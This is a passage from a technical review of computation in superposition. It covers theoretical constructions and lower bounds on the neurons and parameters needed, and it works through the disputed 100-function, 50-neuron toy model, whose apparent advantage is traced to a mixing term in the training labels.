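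### A test on 557 rotations

Linsefors and Bushnaq then checked these estimates in *Rotations in Superposition* by setting a network's weights by hand. They packed 557 small networks of width 4 into a large network of width 1,000, which could hold only 250 if each small network had its own neurons. Each small network rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer if an indicator is 1, and outputs 0 if the indicator is 0. The indicator passes through the two-ReLU step described above, which removes small errors in it.

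They compared the error in the rotated vector with the error from always guessing the average vector. With one small network active, the average error was below this baseline for four of the five rotations, and each of the 557 networks had an error below it for the first two. With two active, the average error was below the baseline for three rotations, but every network's error was below it only for the first. With three active, at least one network's error was not below the baseline even for the first rotation.

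Errors grew faster than the theory predicted. Once noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this a seizure. Their predictions hold when T(w/d)² is below about 0.004. At the widths tested, that means fewer than 250 small networks, no more than would fit if each had its own neurons. If the same threshold holds at larger sizes, a network of width 10,000 could hold 25,000 small networks, ten times as many as with separate neurons. The test therefore supports the estimate only where noise is low, and leaves its main prediction about large networks untested.

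Linsefors and Bushnaq also found two problems with the assumptions when they built the network. The corrected theory had assumed that the weights of different small networks are uncorrelated, but all the rotation networks use the same weights for their indicators. They handled this by embedding the average weights separately from each network's differences from the average. They also found that active small networks must not amplify noise, which was an unstated requirement of the earlier construction. An indicator computed as ReLU(2x − 1) would violate this requirement, because an error in x when x is near 1 would double at every layer, as in the chain of ANDs.

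### One small network at a time

Gibson (2025), in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, eliminates the noise by allowing exactly one small network to be active on each input. Gibson distrusts constructions with noise in their middle layers, because neural networks can greatly magnify small changes in their inputs. When they do, estimates that ignore constant factors give little indication of how large a working network has to be.

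The construction divides each layer into blocks of w neurons and identifies each small network by an ordered pair of blocks, i and j. The input contains the small network's input vector and labels for the two blocks. The large network first loads the vector into block i. The label for j then adds a large negative number to every neuron in the next layer outside block j, so only block j can be active. The weights from block i to block j are the weights of the small network's first layer, and the label for i supplies its biases. The next layer sends the result back from j to i through the weights of the small network's second layer, and the computation alternates between the two blocks until it ends.

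With the widths from the rotation test, 1,000 neurons form 250 blocks of four, which gives 62,500 ordered pairs. The weight matrix between two layers divides into 62,500 four-by-four pieces, one for each small network, so all of its million weights are used. The labels make the network about a quarter wider, because the label that sets the biases takes one neuron per block, or 250, while the label that only silences blocks can be an eight-digit binary number. The network also needs extra layers to load and unload the vector, and most of their weights are unused because the input and output always occupy the same positions.

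Restricting the construction to one active network makes its results exact at any depth. All other blocks are at zero, so nothing can interfere with the active network, and it does not have to tolerate noise. If two small networks were active, with the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4), the labels for blocks 2 and 4 would each silence the other block, so neither could respond. Even if both blocks were open, block 4 would receive the vector from block 1 at full strength through the weights of a third small network, (1, 4). Gibson therefore does not claim that the construction extends directly to several active networks, though the way it controls errors may still be useful there.

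The input labels also specify from the start which small network to run, which a real network would have to work out for itself. A comment under the post describes a more extreme loophole. The embedding of each small network's input could contain a binary description of that network's weights, and the large network could be a general-purpose emulator that runs whatever description it receives. The number of small networks would then no longer depend on the emulator's size, because the embedding would store their weights. Counting only small networks that are very deep compared with the large network's width would partly fix this, because a full description of their weights would not fit into the input.

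## Lower bounds on the neurons and parameters needed

The emulator can run any number of small networks only because their weights are supplied with its input. In an ordinary network, the parameters must specify what to compute, so their number limits how many different tasks the network can perform. Adler and Shavit use this limit to prove what they describe as the first lower bounds for computation in superposition. They show that a network of constant depth needs at least about √m′ neurons to compute m′ chosen functions, and they construct networks that come close to this bound.

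### Counting the functions a network can compute

The argument concerns one fixed architecture that must be able to compute any function in a given family, depending on its parameters. Suppose the parameters take up B bits in total. They then have 2^B possible settings, and each setting produces one function. To cover a family of N functions, the network needs 2^B ≥ N, or

B ≥ log₂ N

The simplest family consists of permutations. The network receives 1,000 features and returns them in an order that its parameters determine. There are 1000! possible orders, and log₂(1000!) is about 8,530, so the parameters need at least 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per parameter, that is 1,067 parameters. A square weight matrix between two layers of n neurons has n² weights, so n must be at least 33.

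For m features, log₂(m!) is about m log₂ m − 1.44m, so the parameters need on the order of m log m bits. If the number of square matrices and the number of bits per parameter are both constant, the network's total number of bits is proportional to n², so the width n must be at least of order √(m log m). This bound depends on both conditions. With three matrices instead of one, the minimum for 1,000 features falls from 33 neurons to 19, and a single parameter of unlimited precision could hold all 8,530 bits.

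The same bound holds for ANDs. A list of m′ ANDs can be arranged in m′! ways, so the parameters need on the order of m′ log m′ bits even if the pairs are fixed and only their order varies. If the pairs vary too, there are more possible lists. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and specifying an ordered list of 1,000 of them takes about 18,930 bits, which requires at least 49 neurons at 8 bits per parameter.

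By the same bound, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n chosen functions. For example, one matrix of 8-bit weights between two layers of 10,000 neurons each can implement arbitrary permutations of at most about 34 million features.

The argument measures the information needed to specify which input goes to which output. It does not depend on ReLUs or superposition, and permuting features does not even require a non-linear function. It therefore applies to any architecture, but it does not limit a network built for one particular function. For example, moving every feature one place along the list is a permutation that a very short program can describe. The bound still holds for nearly all members of the family. Even if descriptions can vary in length, at least 99.9% of the functions need log₂ N − 10 bits or more, because there are too few shorter strings to describe more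 than 0.1% of them.

Adler and Shavit infer a limit on how far pruning or distillation can shrink a model. Shi and colleagues point out that this follows only if the smaller model must be able to compute any function in the family. A model that has to perform only one fixed task may be much more compressible.

Adler and Shavit also sketch an extension of their counting argument to language models. If training the same architecture on different random orderings of a corpus of r words always produced substantially different functions, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits. They do not prove this premise, and by the same counting argument it must be false for some models. A trillion words would require about 38 trillion bits, while 100 billion 16-bit parameters contain only 1.6 trillion. Many orderings would therefore have to produce exactly the same model.

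### Errors and the order of the outputs

Part of the bound for ANDs comes from requiring the outputs to be in a specified order. If only the set of ANDs matters, specifying the 1,000 pairs in the example takes about 10,400 bits instead of 18,930, and the minimum falls from 49 neurons to 37. The general bound without order is m′ log m bits when the m′ ANDs are a small enough fraction of all pairs, and m′ bits when they are a constant fraction.

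Allowing errors requires a different proof. Random errors are easy to remove by running the network several times on the same input and taking the most common answer. A network that always gives the wrong answer on certain inputs is harder to handle. If two functions differ on just one input, the network can use the same parameters for both and be wrong on that input for one of them. Counting all the functions would then overstate the number of parameter settings needed.

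Adler and Shavit therefore count only functions that differ on many inputs. Suppose any two functions in this smaller family differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, and the network is wrong on at most a fraction ε. The network's outputs across all inputs then differ from the correct function on at most ε of the inputs and from every other function in the family on more than ε. The correct function is the closest match, so the parameters still identify it, much as an error-correcting code identifies a message despite some wrong symbols.

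For permutations of m features, there is such a family with at least ((1 − 2ε)m)! members. If the network may be wrong for 10% of 1,000 features, the bound falls from log₂(1000!) to log₂(800!), about 6,570 bits or 29 neurons. If it may be wrong for 25%, the bound falls to about 3,770 bits or 22 neurons. The bound remains of order m log m for any fixed error rate below one half.

For ANDs, the result depends on which inputs count towards the error rate. A random pair of active inputs makes one of the 1,000 chosen ANDs true 0.2% of the time, so a network that always returns zeros is right on 99.8% of pairs. To exclude this solution, Adler and Shavit measure errors only on the m′ pairs that each make one chosen AND true. A trained network with a low average error over all inputs could still fail on most of these pairs, in which case the bound would not apply to it. With errors measured this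 way and the outputs allowed in any order, the bound is of order m′ bits, provided the error rate is below one eighth and the list contains at most half of all pairs.

### A construction with √m′ log m′ neurons

The construction that comes close to this limit has order √m′ · log m′ neurons per layer and allows at most two active features. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(log m′). The preprint's abstract puts the logarithm under the square root, which would make the construction match the lower bound, but the proofs give √m′ · log m′, as does Adler and Shavit's abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference.

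Their method is easiest to see for permutations. Each feature again has a random codeword, which the network reads by averaging. Permuting the features means reading all m of them, reordering them and writing each one into the codeword for its new position. No ReLU comes between these steps, so one can multiply their matrices in advance into a single n × n matrix, and the network never needs m separate coordinates.

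Overlapping codewords add noise. If m features share n neurons and each codeword has k neurons, each neuron belongs to about mk/n codewords. An active feature raises the readout of every other feature by k/n on average. These errors add up over the mk/n features that share a neuron, so the noise in that neuron is about mk²/n². With k of order log m, the noise stays below a fixed level when n is of order √m log m, and ReLUs can then remove it by rounding.

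For example, with a million features and codewords of 20 neurons, a layer of 200,000 neurons has an average noise of 0.01. A rough count suggests that rounding then gives the right result at every neuron when any one feature is active alone. The layer has a fifth as many neurons as features, but far more than the counting bound of about 1,500 for one matrix of 8-bit weights.

For ANDs, the wiring depends on how many outputs each input affects, which Adler and Shavit call its feature influence. They call an input light if it affects at most m′^(1/4) outputs and heavy otherwise. With m′ = 10,000 ANDs, the cutoff is 10 outputs.

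If both inputs of an AND are light, the AND gets its own channel, a random set of about log m′ neurons. The network sends both inputs to every neuron in the channel, and these neurons compute the AND using a bias of −1. The next matrix averages over the channel and writes the result into a new codeword for the following layer. Adler and Shavit say later work found this routing in small trained networks.

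Channels overlap, so two active inputs can by chance connect to the same neurons outside any channel they share. Suppose a layer has 4,000 neurons and each channel has 15. An input with influence 10 connects to about 150 neurons, and two such inputs share about 6 by chance. The stray outputs from these neurons spread over many channels and add only about 0.05 to each neuron in the next layer, where a correct value is 1. If both inputs had influence 100, they would share about 390 neurons, and the noise would be about 3.7. Separate channels for ANDs therefore work for light inputs but not for heavy ones.

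With stored inputs, a bias of −1 again lets positive errors through at neurons with one active input, although the proof assumes that the ReLU removes this noise. Changing the bias to −1.5 and doubling the outputs fixes this without adding neurons.

If both inputs are heavy, the network uses random wiring like that of universal AND, so each input connects to the same neurons whichever ANDs it belongs to. In the example, each input connects to one neuron in ten. This works only if there are far fewer inputs than ANDs, because every absent input connected to a neuron can add noise to it. Heavy inputs always meet this condition because each belongs to many ANDs. Ten thousand ANDs have 20,000 input slots, so fewer than 2,000 inputs can each belong to more than ten ANDs.

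If one input is heavy and the other light, the heavy input gets a random set of neurons, and its light partners connect to some of the neurons in that set. An input that affects more than √m′ outputs (100 in the example) would put too many light partners on the same neurons. Adler and Shavit therefore store each of these very heavy inputs on separate neurons and connect it to a constant fraction of the layer. If two of them were active together, they would cause false outputs throughout this part of the network, so one extra neuron detects that case and switches the part off. The wiring for two heavy inputs computes their AND instead.

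Each case has its own neurons, which changes the total width only by a constant factor. ReLUs round every result to exactly 0 or 1 before the next step, so any number of these networks can run in sequence without accumulating errors. Random wiring occasionally fails, but the designer can test it on every pair of inputs and redraw it if necessary.

Allowing more active inputs requires a much wider network. Adler and Shavit make copies of the network and assign inputs to them at random, so that every pair of active inputs shares at least one copy with no other active input. With up to v active inputs, this multiplies the width by order v·2^v·log m. For ten active inputs among a million, the method needs about 65,000 pairs of copies. With constant factors set to 1, the network is then wider than one with a neuron for every AND, even if the task includes all 500 billion pairs. The √m′ log m′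 construction is therefore efficient only when very few inputs are active, although the lower bound already holds with two.

### Why universal AND does not contradict the bound

The universal AND construction can seem to break this bound. When at most two of a million inputs are active, it can represent all 500 billion pairwise ANDs with errors below a quarter, using about 88,000 neurons. The counting bound for 500 billion outputs in a specified order is about 18.7 trillion bits, or 1.5 million neurons with one matrix of 8-bit weights.

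Accuracy does not explain the difference. Shi and colleagues note that a readout with an error below one half becomes exact once a threshold rounds it to 0 or 1.

The bound concerns a family of functions, whereas universal AND always computes the same list of pairs. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, its family has only one member, so the logarithm of the family's size is log₂ 1 = 0.

If the order does matter, the readouts specify it, and the count of 88,000 neurons does not include them. Each AND has a readout with about 220 non-zero weights, which makes 110 trillion weights in all, more than enough to hold the 18.7 trillion bits. But the readouts only make the ANDs available for reading and do not put them into superposition for the next layer. To do that, the network would have to combine the readouts into a square matrix, as in the permutation example, and a matrix for 88,000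 neurons holds only 62 billion bits at 8 bits per weight.

Adler and Shavit attribute the smaller width to universal AND's use of separate coordinates for inputs and outputs. This is only part of the explanation, because they also state that their bound on parameters holds whether or not inputs and outputs are in superposition. When outputs have separate coordinates, the readout matrix is much larger than a square one, so the network can have few neurons without having few parameters, and the bound on neurons doesn't apply.

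### The gap between storing and computing

A layer can store m′ sparse features in O(log m′) dimensions, but a constant-depth network needs exponentially more neurons, Ω(√(m′ log m′)), to compute m′ chosen functions. Increasing the number of features from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the dimensions needed to store them. The minimum width for permuting them with one matrix of 8-bit weights rises from 33 neurons to about 1,500.

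The gap between storing features and computing with them is in width, and it largely disappears when one counts parameters. Reading m′ stored features takes m′ readout vectors of about log m′ numbers each, or m′ log m′ numbers in total, which is also the order of the lower bound for computing. Storage results normally don't count these readouts because they concern only what the activation vector contains. The gap also depends on constant depth, because the counting argument gives a lower bound on the total number of parameters and so doesn't rule out a very narrow network with enough layers.

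Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it computes. Their proofs support the parameter count as an upper limit, up to logarithmic factors, when the functions are arbitrary. A trained network could compute far fewer features than this limit, and a network whose functions follow a regular pattern could compute more, as universal AND does.

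### How wide a stored vector must be to read every AND

These bounds leave the constant factors open. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the leading constants for a simpler problem, in which a separate unit reads each AND from one stored vector. Each of m features has a random direction in d dimensions, and the stored vector is the sum of the directions of k randomly chosen active features. The unit for a pair adds the readouts of its two features and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, which the paper calls the bias. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so a threshold of 1.5 is the natural choice.

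The number of dimensions needed depends on which of two criteria defines success. One requires the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, and the other requires the probability that every output is correct to approach one. The formulas give these widths for ten active features among a million.

| Criterion | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors approaches 0 | 2,580 | 1,520 |
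| Probability of no errors approaches 1 | 2,190 | 1,370 |

The formulas become exact only as k grows, and k = 10 is small. A finite-size version of the second row gives about 1,460 and 740 dimensions. The comparison between the criteria is therefore more informative here than the absolute numbers.

The criteria differ because the units share readouts. With ten active features, about 10 million pairs have exactly one active member, and their units fail if interference adds more than 0.5 to the sum of the two readouts. The interference in one readout has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). Each sum combines one of the ten active readouts with one of a million inactive ones. The largest errors in these two groups are about 2.1 and 5.3 times √(k/d), so the error in a sum typically doesn't exceed 7.4 times √(k/d), and keeping it below 0.5 takes 2,190 dimensions. If the 10 million sums were independent,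 the largest error would be about 8.0 times √(k/d), and keeping it below 0.5 would take 2,580 dimensions.

The expected number of errors is harder to reduce because errors occur together. On rare inputs, one active feature has an unusually high readout, which pushes many of its pairs over the threshold. These inputs barely change the probability of a perfect result, but each adds so many errors that the average stays high.

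A test on a limited sample can miss errors. With 1,024 active features among about a trillion, Li and colleagues calculated an expected 0.327 errors per input at one width, but the average over 4,096 simulated inputs was only 0.063. For a trained layer, a low average error on a test set and a high proportion of perfect results are therefore separate findings.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of dimensions needed because far more units could fire wrongly than should fire. With ten active features, only 45 pairs have both members active, while 10 million have just one. For the second criterion, the best threshold is about 1.63, which leaves a margin of 0.63 against false positives and 0.37 against false negatives. In the simulations with 1,024 active features, a similar adjustment raised the number of inputs with perfect results from 2 to 3,984 out of 4,096 at the same width.

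Rounding each feature to 0 or 1 before taking ANDs would reduce the width further, from 1,370 dimensions to about 550 by the same asymptotic formulas. The width falls because rounding only has to separate the lowest active readout from the highest inactive one, whereas a direct AND has to separate the sum of the two lowest active readouts from the sum of the highest active readout and the highest inactive one. But rounding this way takes an extra unit for each of the million features.

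All these widths are for random inputs and grow roughly in proportion to k log m. If the network must be correct for every possible set of active features, the required width grows as k² log m when m is much larger than k, because in some sets the features' directions all interfere with the same unit.

The results also depend on storing features along random directions. Li and colleagues describe a non-linear code that needs only 2k numbers. Number the features from 1 to m and form the polynomial

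q(y) = the product of (y − l)² over all active features l

The polynomial q(y) is zero when y is the index of an active feature and positive for every other feature, so q(i) + q(j) is zero only if features i and j are both active. This sum is a linear function of the polynomial's coefficients, so one threshold unit can compute the AND from them. For ten active features the code has 20 coefficients, but with a million features in total they can be as large as 10¹²⁰, far beyond the precision of any practical network.

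In Li and colleagues' model, reading all 500 billion ANDs takes 500 billion units. The units share the stored vector but not their non-linear operations, so this isn't computation in superposition in the sense used here. The thresholds determine how wide the storage must be, but not how many neurons could compute the ANDs.

They also leave out the dimensions needed to store the results. Ten active features make 45 ANDs true, so the vector that stores the results has more active features than the input vector. Under the expected-error criterion with the best threshold, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 4,600 dimensions for the results, about three times the 1,520 for the inputs. This figure is also rough, because the formula assumes many more than 45 active outputs.

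## The disputed toy model with 100 functions and 50 neurons

The networks in these proofs have random or hand-chosen weights, so they are weak evidence about what training produces. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small network that seemed to compute in superposition. It had to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and its error was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues later traced this advantage to an unintended term in the training labels.

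### A test case for parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues built the network to test parameter decomposition, a method for taking networks apart. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors, called parameter components, each of which should correspond to one mechanism. A component need not follow the network's architecture. Apollo Research, where the researchers developed the method, gave the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact could belong to many neurons in several layers and still form one component.

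The components must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible to process any one input. Each component should also be simple, which in practice means its matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix computes one weighted sum of its inputs and writes it along one direction, and a rank-r matrix is a sum of r such matrices. Braun and colleagues' version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the most influential components and adjusts them until the output matches the full network's.

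To test such a method, researchers need a network whose mechanisms they already know. When 50 neurons compute 100 functions, the right answer has 100 components, so the method can't find it by listing the neurons, as it could if each function had its own neuron. Braun and colleagues also thought that networks trained on realistic tasks may often perform more computations than they have neurons.

Lee Sharkey, one of the authors, described the mechanism they had in mind in episode 41 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025). The network would spread each ReLU function over several neurons, and the sets of neurons for different functions would overlap little, much like the codewords in the theoretical constructions.

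### The network and its task

The input x is a list of 100 numbers. Each number is non-zero with probability p = 0.01, and the non-zero values are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. About 37% of inputs have no non-zero numbers, another 37% have one, and the rest have two or more.

A fixed random matrix W_E, the embedding, assigns each feature a unit vector in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. The 50 neurons read from the residual stream through the weights W_in and add their results to it through the weights W_out. A residual connection carries the embedded input past the neurons unchanged. At the end, the transposed matrix W_Eᵀ reads each feature along its own direction, so the output is

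ŷ = W_Eᵀ(W_E x + W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x))

The target for each feature is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), which equals 2xᵢ for positive inputs and xᵢ for negative ones. The residual connection is meant to supply xᵢ, so the neurons are left to compute ReLU(xᵢ). Training adjusts the neurons' weights but not the embedding.

With 100 features in 1,000 dimensions, storage is not the bottleneck, so the task tests only whether 50 neurons can share 100 functions.

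### The naive baseline and the trained network

The naive baseline gives 50 functions a neuron each. For an ignored function the neurons contribute 0 instead of ReLU(x), so when the feature is active the average squared error is

½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667

The factor ½ is the density of a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, and negative inputs add nothing because their ReLU is zero. Half of the functions have this error and half have none, so the average is 1/12, or 0.0833. This average is the loss per feature, which is the mean squared error divided by p so that results at different levels of sparsity can be compared.

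The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all features nearly alike. When Braun and colleagues activated one feature at a time, the 100 response curves had almost the same shape, each an imperfect ReLU added to the input. For an input of 1 the output was about 1.6 instead of 2, so the neurons added 0.6 to the input instead of 1. Braun and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the squared-error loss. Larger output weights could bring the output up to 2, but they would also increase the errors in other features' outputs and raise the overall loss.

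Braun and colleagues were unsure whether their network performed computation in superposition, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation". Its low loss and even treatment of the functions together look like good evidence that the functions share the neurons efficiently. But computation in superposition should depend on sparse inputs, and they suspected that their network's solutions depended on sparsity less than expected. Experiments to settle the matter turned out to be more complicated than they had seemed. In the June 2025 podcast, Sharkey still left open whether compressed computation was the same as the computation in superposition described in the theoretical work, or as that in Elhage and colleagues' toy model.

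The loss of 0.06 was itself a warning sign, because no layer of 50 neurons could reach it if the neurons only had to supply ReLU(x). All the neurons' contributions pass through W_out, so they lie in one 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space. When one feature is active with value 1, the correct contribution is 1 for that feature and 0 for all others, so the 100 features give 100 perpendicular unit vectors. Any 50-dimensional subspace captures exactly half of their total squared length, and the other half is unavoidable error. Averaging over the values of x again gives a minimum loss of ½ × 1/6 = 0.0833. Inputs with several active features hardly change this limit, which is 0.0830 at p = 0.01.

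The naive baseline is therefore practically optimal under squared error, and sharing neurons can at best equal it. Suppose two features share the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which sends half of its output to each. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both outputs are 0.5, so the total squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the neuron instead serves only one feature, the error is 0 when that feature is active and 1 when the other is, which also averages 0.5. A network that had a loss well below 0.0833 must have been solving a different problem.

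### How the residual connection changes the labels

Jai Bhagat, Sara Molas-Medina, Giorgi Giglemiani and Stefan Heimersheim identified that problem. They published their analysis as a forum post in June 2025, then as a paper at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop and as a preprint in June 2026. Heimersheim had been a core contributor to the original work.

Their derivation starts from the output formula and multiplies out the bracket:

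ŷ = W_Eᵀ W_E x + W_Eᵀ W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x)

The first term is what the residual connection delivers. If the embedding vectors w₁, …, w₁₀₀ were exactly perpendicular, W_Eᵀ W_E would be the identity matrix I and this term would be x. But random vectors overlap slightly, so W_Eᵀ W_E has ones on its diagonal and the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ everywhere else. Bhagat and colleagues define the difference as the mixing matrix:

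M = I − W_Eᵀ W_E

The residual connection therefore delivers x − Mx instead of x. Subtracting this from the target x + ReLU(x) leaves what the neurons have to produce:

ReLU(x) + Mx

The neurons' target for feature i is thus ReLU(xᵢ) plus a small multiple of every other active input. (The paper's main text writes the product as W_E W_Eᵀ, but in the notation of the derivation that matrix would have 1,000 rows and columns instead of 100.)

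Absorbing the two fixed embedding matrices into the neurons' weights then leaves a plain layer with 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 100 outputs, trained on the labels ReLU(x) + Mx. This simplification loses nothing because the 100 embedding vectors are linearly independent, so the neurons can read any combination of the features.

Bhagat and colleagues call M noise, but it is a fixed matrix. The overlaps are set at random when the researcher draws the embedding, and they never change after that. If w₇ and w₄₂ overlap by 0.03, an input of x₄₂ = 1 always adds 0.03 to the output for feature 7, and training always rewards the neurons for subtracting 0.03 there. When x₄₂ = −1, the correction is always to add 0.03. A network can learn these corrections, whereas it couldn't predict random noise on the inputs.

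Braun and colleagues knew that the embedding was not a perfect identity. They checked where the errors in inactive features' outputs came from and found that the neurons contributed much more than the residual connection. Each overlap is small, about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03, but they missed the effect of the overlaps on the neurons' task.

### Why extra terms in the labels lower the loss

A network can do better when it has more to compute, as a case with two features and one neuron shows. Suppose the mixing matrix adds 0.2 of each input to the other feature's label. For x₁ = 1, the labels are then 1 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0. A shared neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) contributes a fixed multiple of its output to each feature, and the best multiple is now 0.6 for both. Each error is 0.4, so the squared errors add up to 0.32, compared with 0.5 without the mixing. For x₁ = −1, the neuron outputs 0, but the other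 feature's label is −0.2, which adds 0.04. The total is 0.36, and multiplying by 1/6 gives a loss of 0.06.

The shared neuron still leaks one feature into the other's output, but some of that leak now matches the label. A neuron used only for x₁ doesn't get this benefit, and its average loss over the two features rises from 0.083 to 0.093 because the labels it can't match have become larger.

The overlaps in the actual network are much smaller than 0.2, but each feature overlaps with 99 others, and the layer can use the favourable combinations. These can be found from the eigenvectors of M, the input patterns v for which Mv = λv. For positive inputs the labels are (I + M)x, so mixing scales the labels along an eigenvector by a factor of 1 + λ. About half of the eigenvalues λ are positive, which stretches the labels, and half are negative, which shrinks them. Fifty neurons can reproduce at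 most 50 directions, so the best layer keeps the stretched directions and drops the shrunk ones. Without M, all 100 directions matter equally and any choice of 50 gives the same error.

This gives a new lower limit on the loss. For a random embedding of 100 features in 1,000 dimensions, the eigenvalues of M range from about −0.73 to 0.53, and the limit is about 0.058.

| Layer of 50 neurons, sparse inputs | Labels ReLU(x) | Labels ReLU(x) + Mx, with M from the embedding |
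|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each of 50 functions | 0.083 | about 0.11 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.083 | about 0.058 |
| Trained network | no better than 0.083 | about 0.06 |

The calculation also predicts how far the trained network falls short. For an active input of 1, a layer that keeps the best 50 directions contributes 0.63 on average, so the full output is 1.63. Braun and colleagues measured 1.6.

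The losses in the second column should be compared with the loss of a naive network on the same labels, which is about 0.11 even when each neuron's output weights are adapted to M. Bhagat and colleagues kept the 0.0833 line for comparison with the original paper and noted that the naive solution would need adjusting. The trained network's advantage over dedicated neurons was therefore larger than the 0.0833 line suggested, but it would disappear without the mixing term.

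### Removing and resizing the mixing matrix

Bhagat and colleagues established the role of M by experiment, using their simplified layer, in which they could set M freely and retrain the network. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs.

They then replaced the embedding's M with a matrix of independent random numbers. As in the original setup, the network's loss was below the naive loss on sparse inputs and above it on denser ones. When the random matrix was also symmetric, meaning that feature i affects label j as much as feature j affects label i, the results matched the original ones almost exactly. The embedding's own M is symmetric because wᵢ·wⱼ equals wⱼ·wᵢ. Symmetry helps because a neuron shared by two features gains when each feature affects the other's label in the same way. Independent effects often have opposite signs and partly cancel.

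The next experiment varied the standard deviation σ of the random entries from 0 to 0.08, with a separate network trained for each value. The loss fell steadily until σ reached about 0.03, then rose. If the advantage came from a clever way to compute 100 ReLUs, adding unrelated terms to the labels should not improve it.

The limit on 50 neurons accounts for this shape. For a random M without symmetry, it is roughly

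0.0833 × (1 − 12σ + 200σ²)

The middle term is the gain from dropping the directions that mixing has shrunk. The last term is the penalty for the additional label content that the neurons can't reproduce. For small σ the gain dominates, so the limit falls almost linearly as σ grows. It reaches its minimum of about 0.068 at σ = 0.03 and returns to the naive level at σ = 0.06.

The entries of the embedding's M have a standard deviation of 0.032, close to the best value in the sweep. Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the naive baseline at that size, while small residual streams gave more interference and worse results. With 100 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.1, larger than any in the sweep. With a million, it would be about 0.001, and the lowest possible loss would be 0.082, hardly better than the naive baseline. Choosing the width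 this way therefore favoured an M with entries of about the most helpful size.

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing term M is only a training aid that guides the network to a solution that works without it but is hard to find from a random start. They trained a network with M, then continued its training on clean labels, with M set to zero. The loss immediately returned to the naive level. No other outcome was possible, because the limit of 0.083 for clean labels applies however the network reached its weights.

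The same limit weakens one step in their argument, the claim that a network computing in superposition should still beat the naive loss when M is zero. Under squared error with sparse inputs, no network with 50 neurons can beat it, whether or not its functions share neurons. So although the experiments identify the source of the advantage very well, a loss of 0.083 on clean labels does not by itself show that the neurons have stopped sharing functions. Showing that requires looking at how the error is distributed over the features, or at the weights.

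### What the weights reveal

Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions each neuron reads from and writes to lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. The overlap was similar for the space spanned by the top 50 singular vectors of I + M, the directions that this matrix stretches most. They also multiplied W_out by W_in, which gives the layer's effect without the ReLUs, and applied the product to each singular vector. It preserved roughly the top 50 and strongly weakened the rest, with a sharp drop near the fiftieth.

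A drop at 50 would appear in any case, because the product of these two matrices has a rank of at most 50, so the evidence is which 50 directions survive. Training on clean labels would not favor these directions, and the embedding determines them independently of the ReLU functions. They match the directions a layer should keep if it uses M to lower its loss.

The entries of W_out W_in correlate strongly with the corresponding entries of M, except that the diagonal entries, which give each feature's effect on its own output, are shifted by a constant. This is expected if the layer approximates I + M, with the identity part coming from the ReLU targets. W_in is mostly non-negative, and both weight matrices are sparse, with a few large entries and many small ones.

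These observations suggested a way to set the weights by hand. Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a matrix as the product of two smaller ones, one of which has no negative entries. Bhagat and colleagues applied it to M and used the non-negative factor as W_in and the other as W_out. Non-negative input weights suit a ReLU layer. When only one input is non-zero, a positive value switches on every neuron it connects to, so the layer acts as the product of the two matrices, and a negative value switches on none, so the layer contributes 0.

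This network beat the naive loss for a range of σ without training on any examples, so knowledge of M alone is enough to get an advantage. It is less clear how much of the trained network it explains, and the researchers' own description changed. In the 2025 post, they listed among their contributions that its loss was qualitatively and quantitatively similar to the trained network's, but in the results they reported a higher loss and a narrower range of success. In the 2026 paper, Bhagat and colleagues say only that it reproduces the general shape of the loss curve and does not match the trained model. Its weights are also less sparse than the trained ones.

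### A different solution for dense inputs

The original suspicion that sparsity mattered little has a separate explanation. Bhagat and colleagues trained networks at many values of p, then tested each one at other values. The networks fell into two groups. Those trained on sparse inputs, with p up to about 0.05, responded similarly to all 100 features and did well on sparse inputs but less well on dense ones. Their weights for each feature added up to around 70% of the full response. Those trained with p above about 0.2 gave 50 features a neuron each and responded to them almost fully, but barely responded to the other 50.

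The two kinds of network used unrelated mechanisms, but Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the value of p on which it was trained. Both kinds beat the naive baseline in their own range of p, so the results looked like one solution that worked at every level of sparsity.

The dense solution is the naive baseline plus a constant output for each ignored function. The correct output for an ignored function is ReLU(x), which is never negative and averages p/4 over all inputs. Outputting p/4 instead of 0 therefore lowers the loss for that function from 1/6 to 1/6 − p/16. At p = 0.5, the loss drops from 0.167 to 0.135. At p = 0.01, it drops by less than 0.001, so the constant barely helps when inputs are sparse.

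The simplified layer has no bias terms, so it can't output a constant directly. Bhagat and colleagues proposed that it approximates one using the neurons of the other 50 features. When many features are active, the sum of these neurons' outputs varies little from one input to the next, so a small positive multiple of it works almost like a constant. They built such a network by hand, using clean labels, and it matched or outperformed the trained ones at high p. Its average loss is also close to ½(1/6 − p/16), the lowest that any 50 neurons could achieve on these labels. The network doesn't compute in superposition, since each neuron computes one function and half of the functions go uncomputed.

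### What remains unexplained

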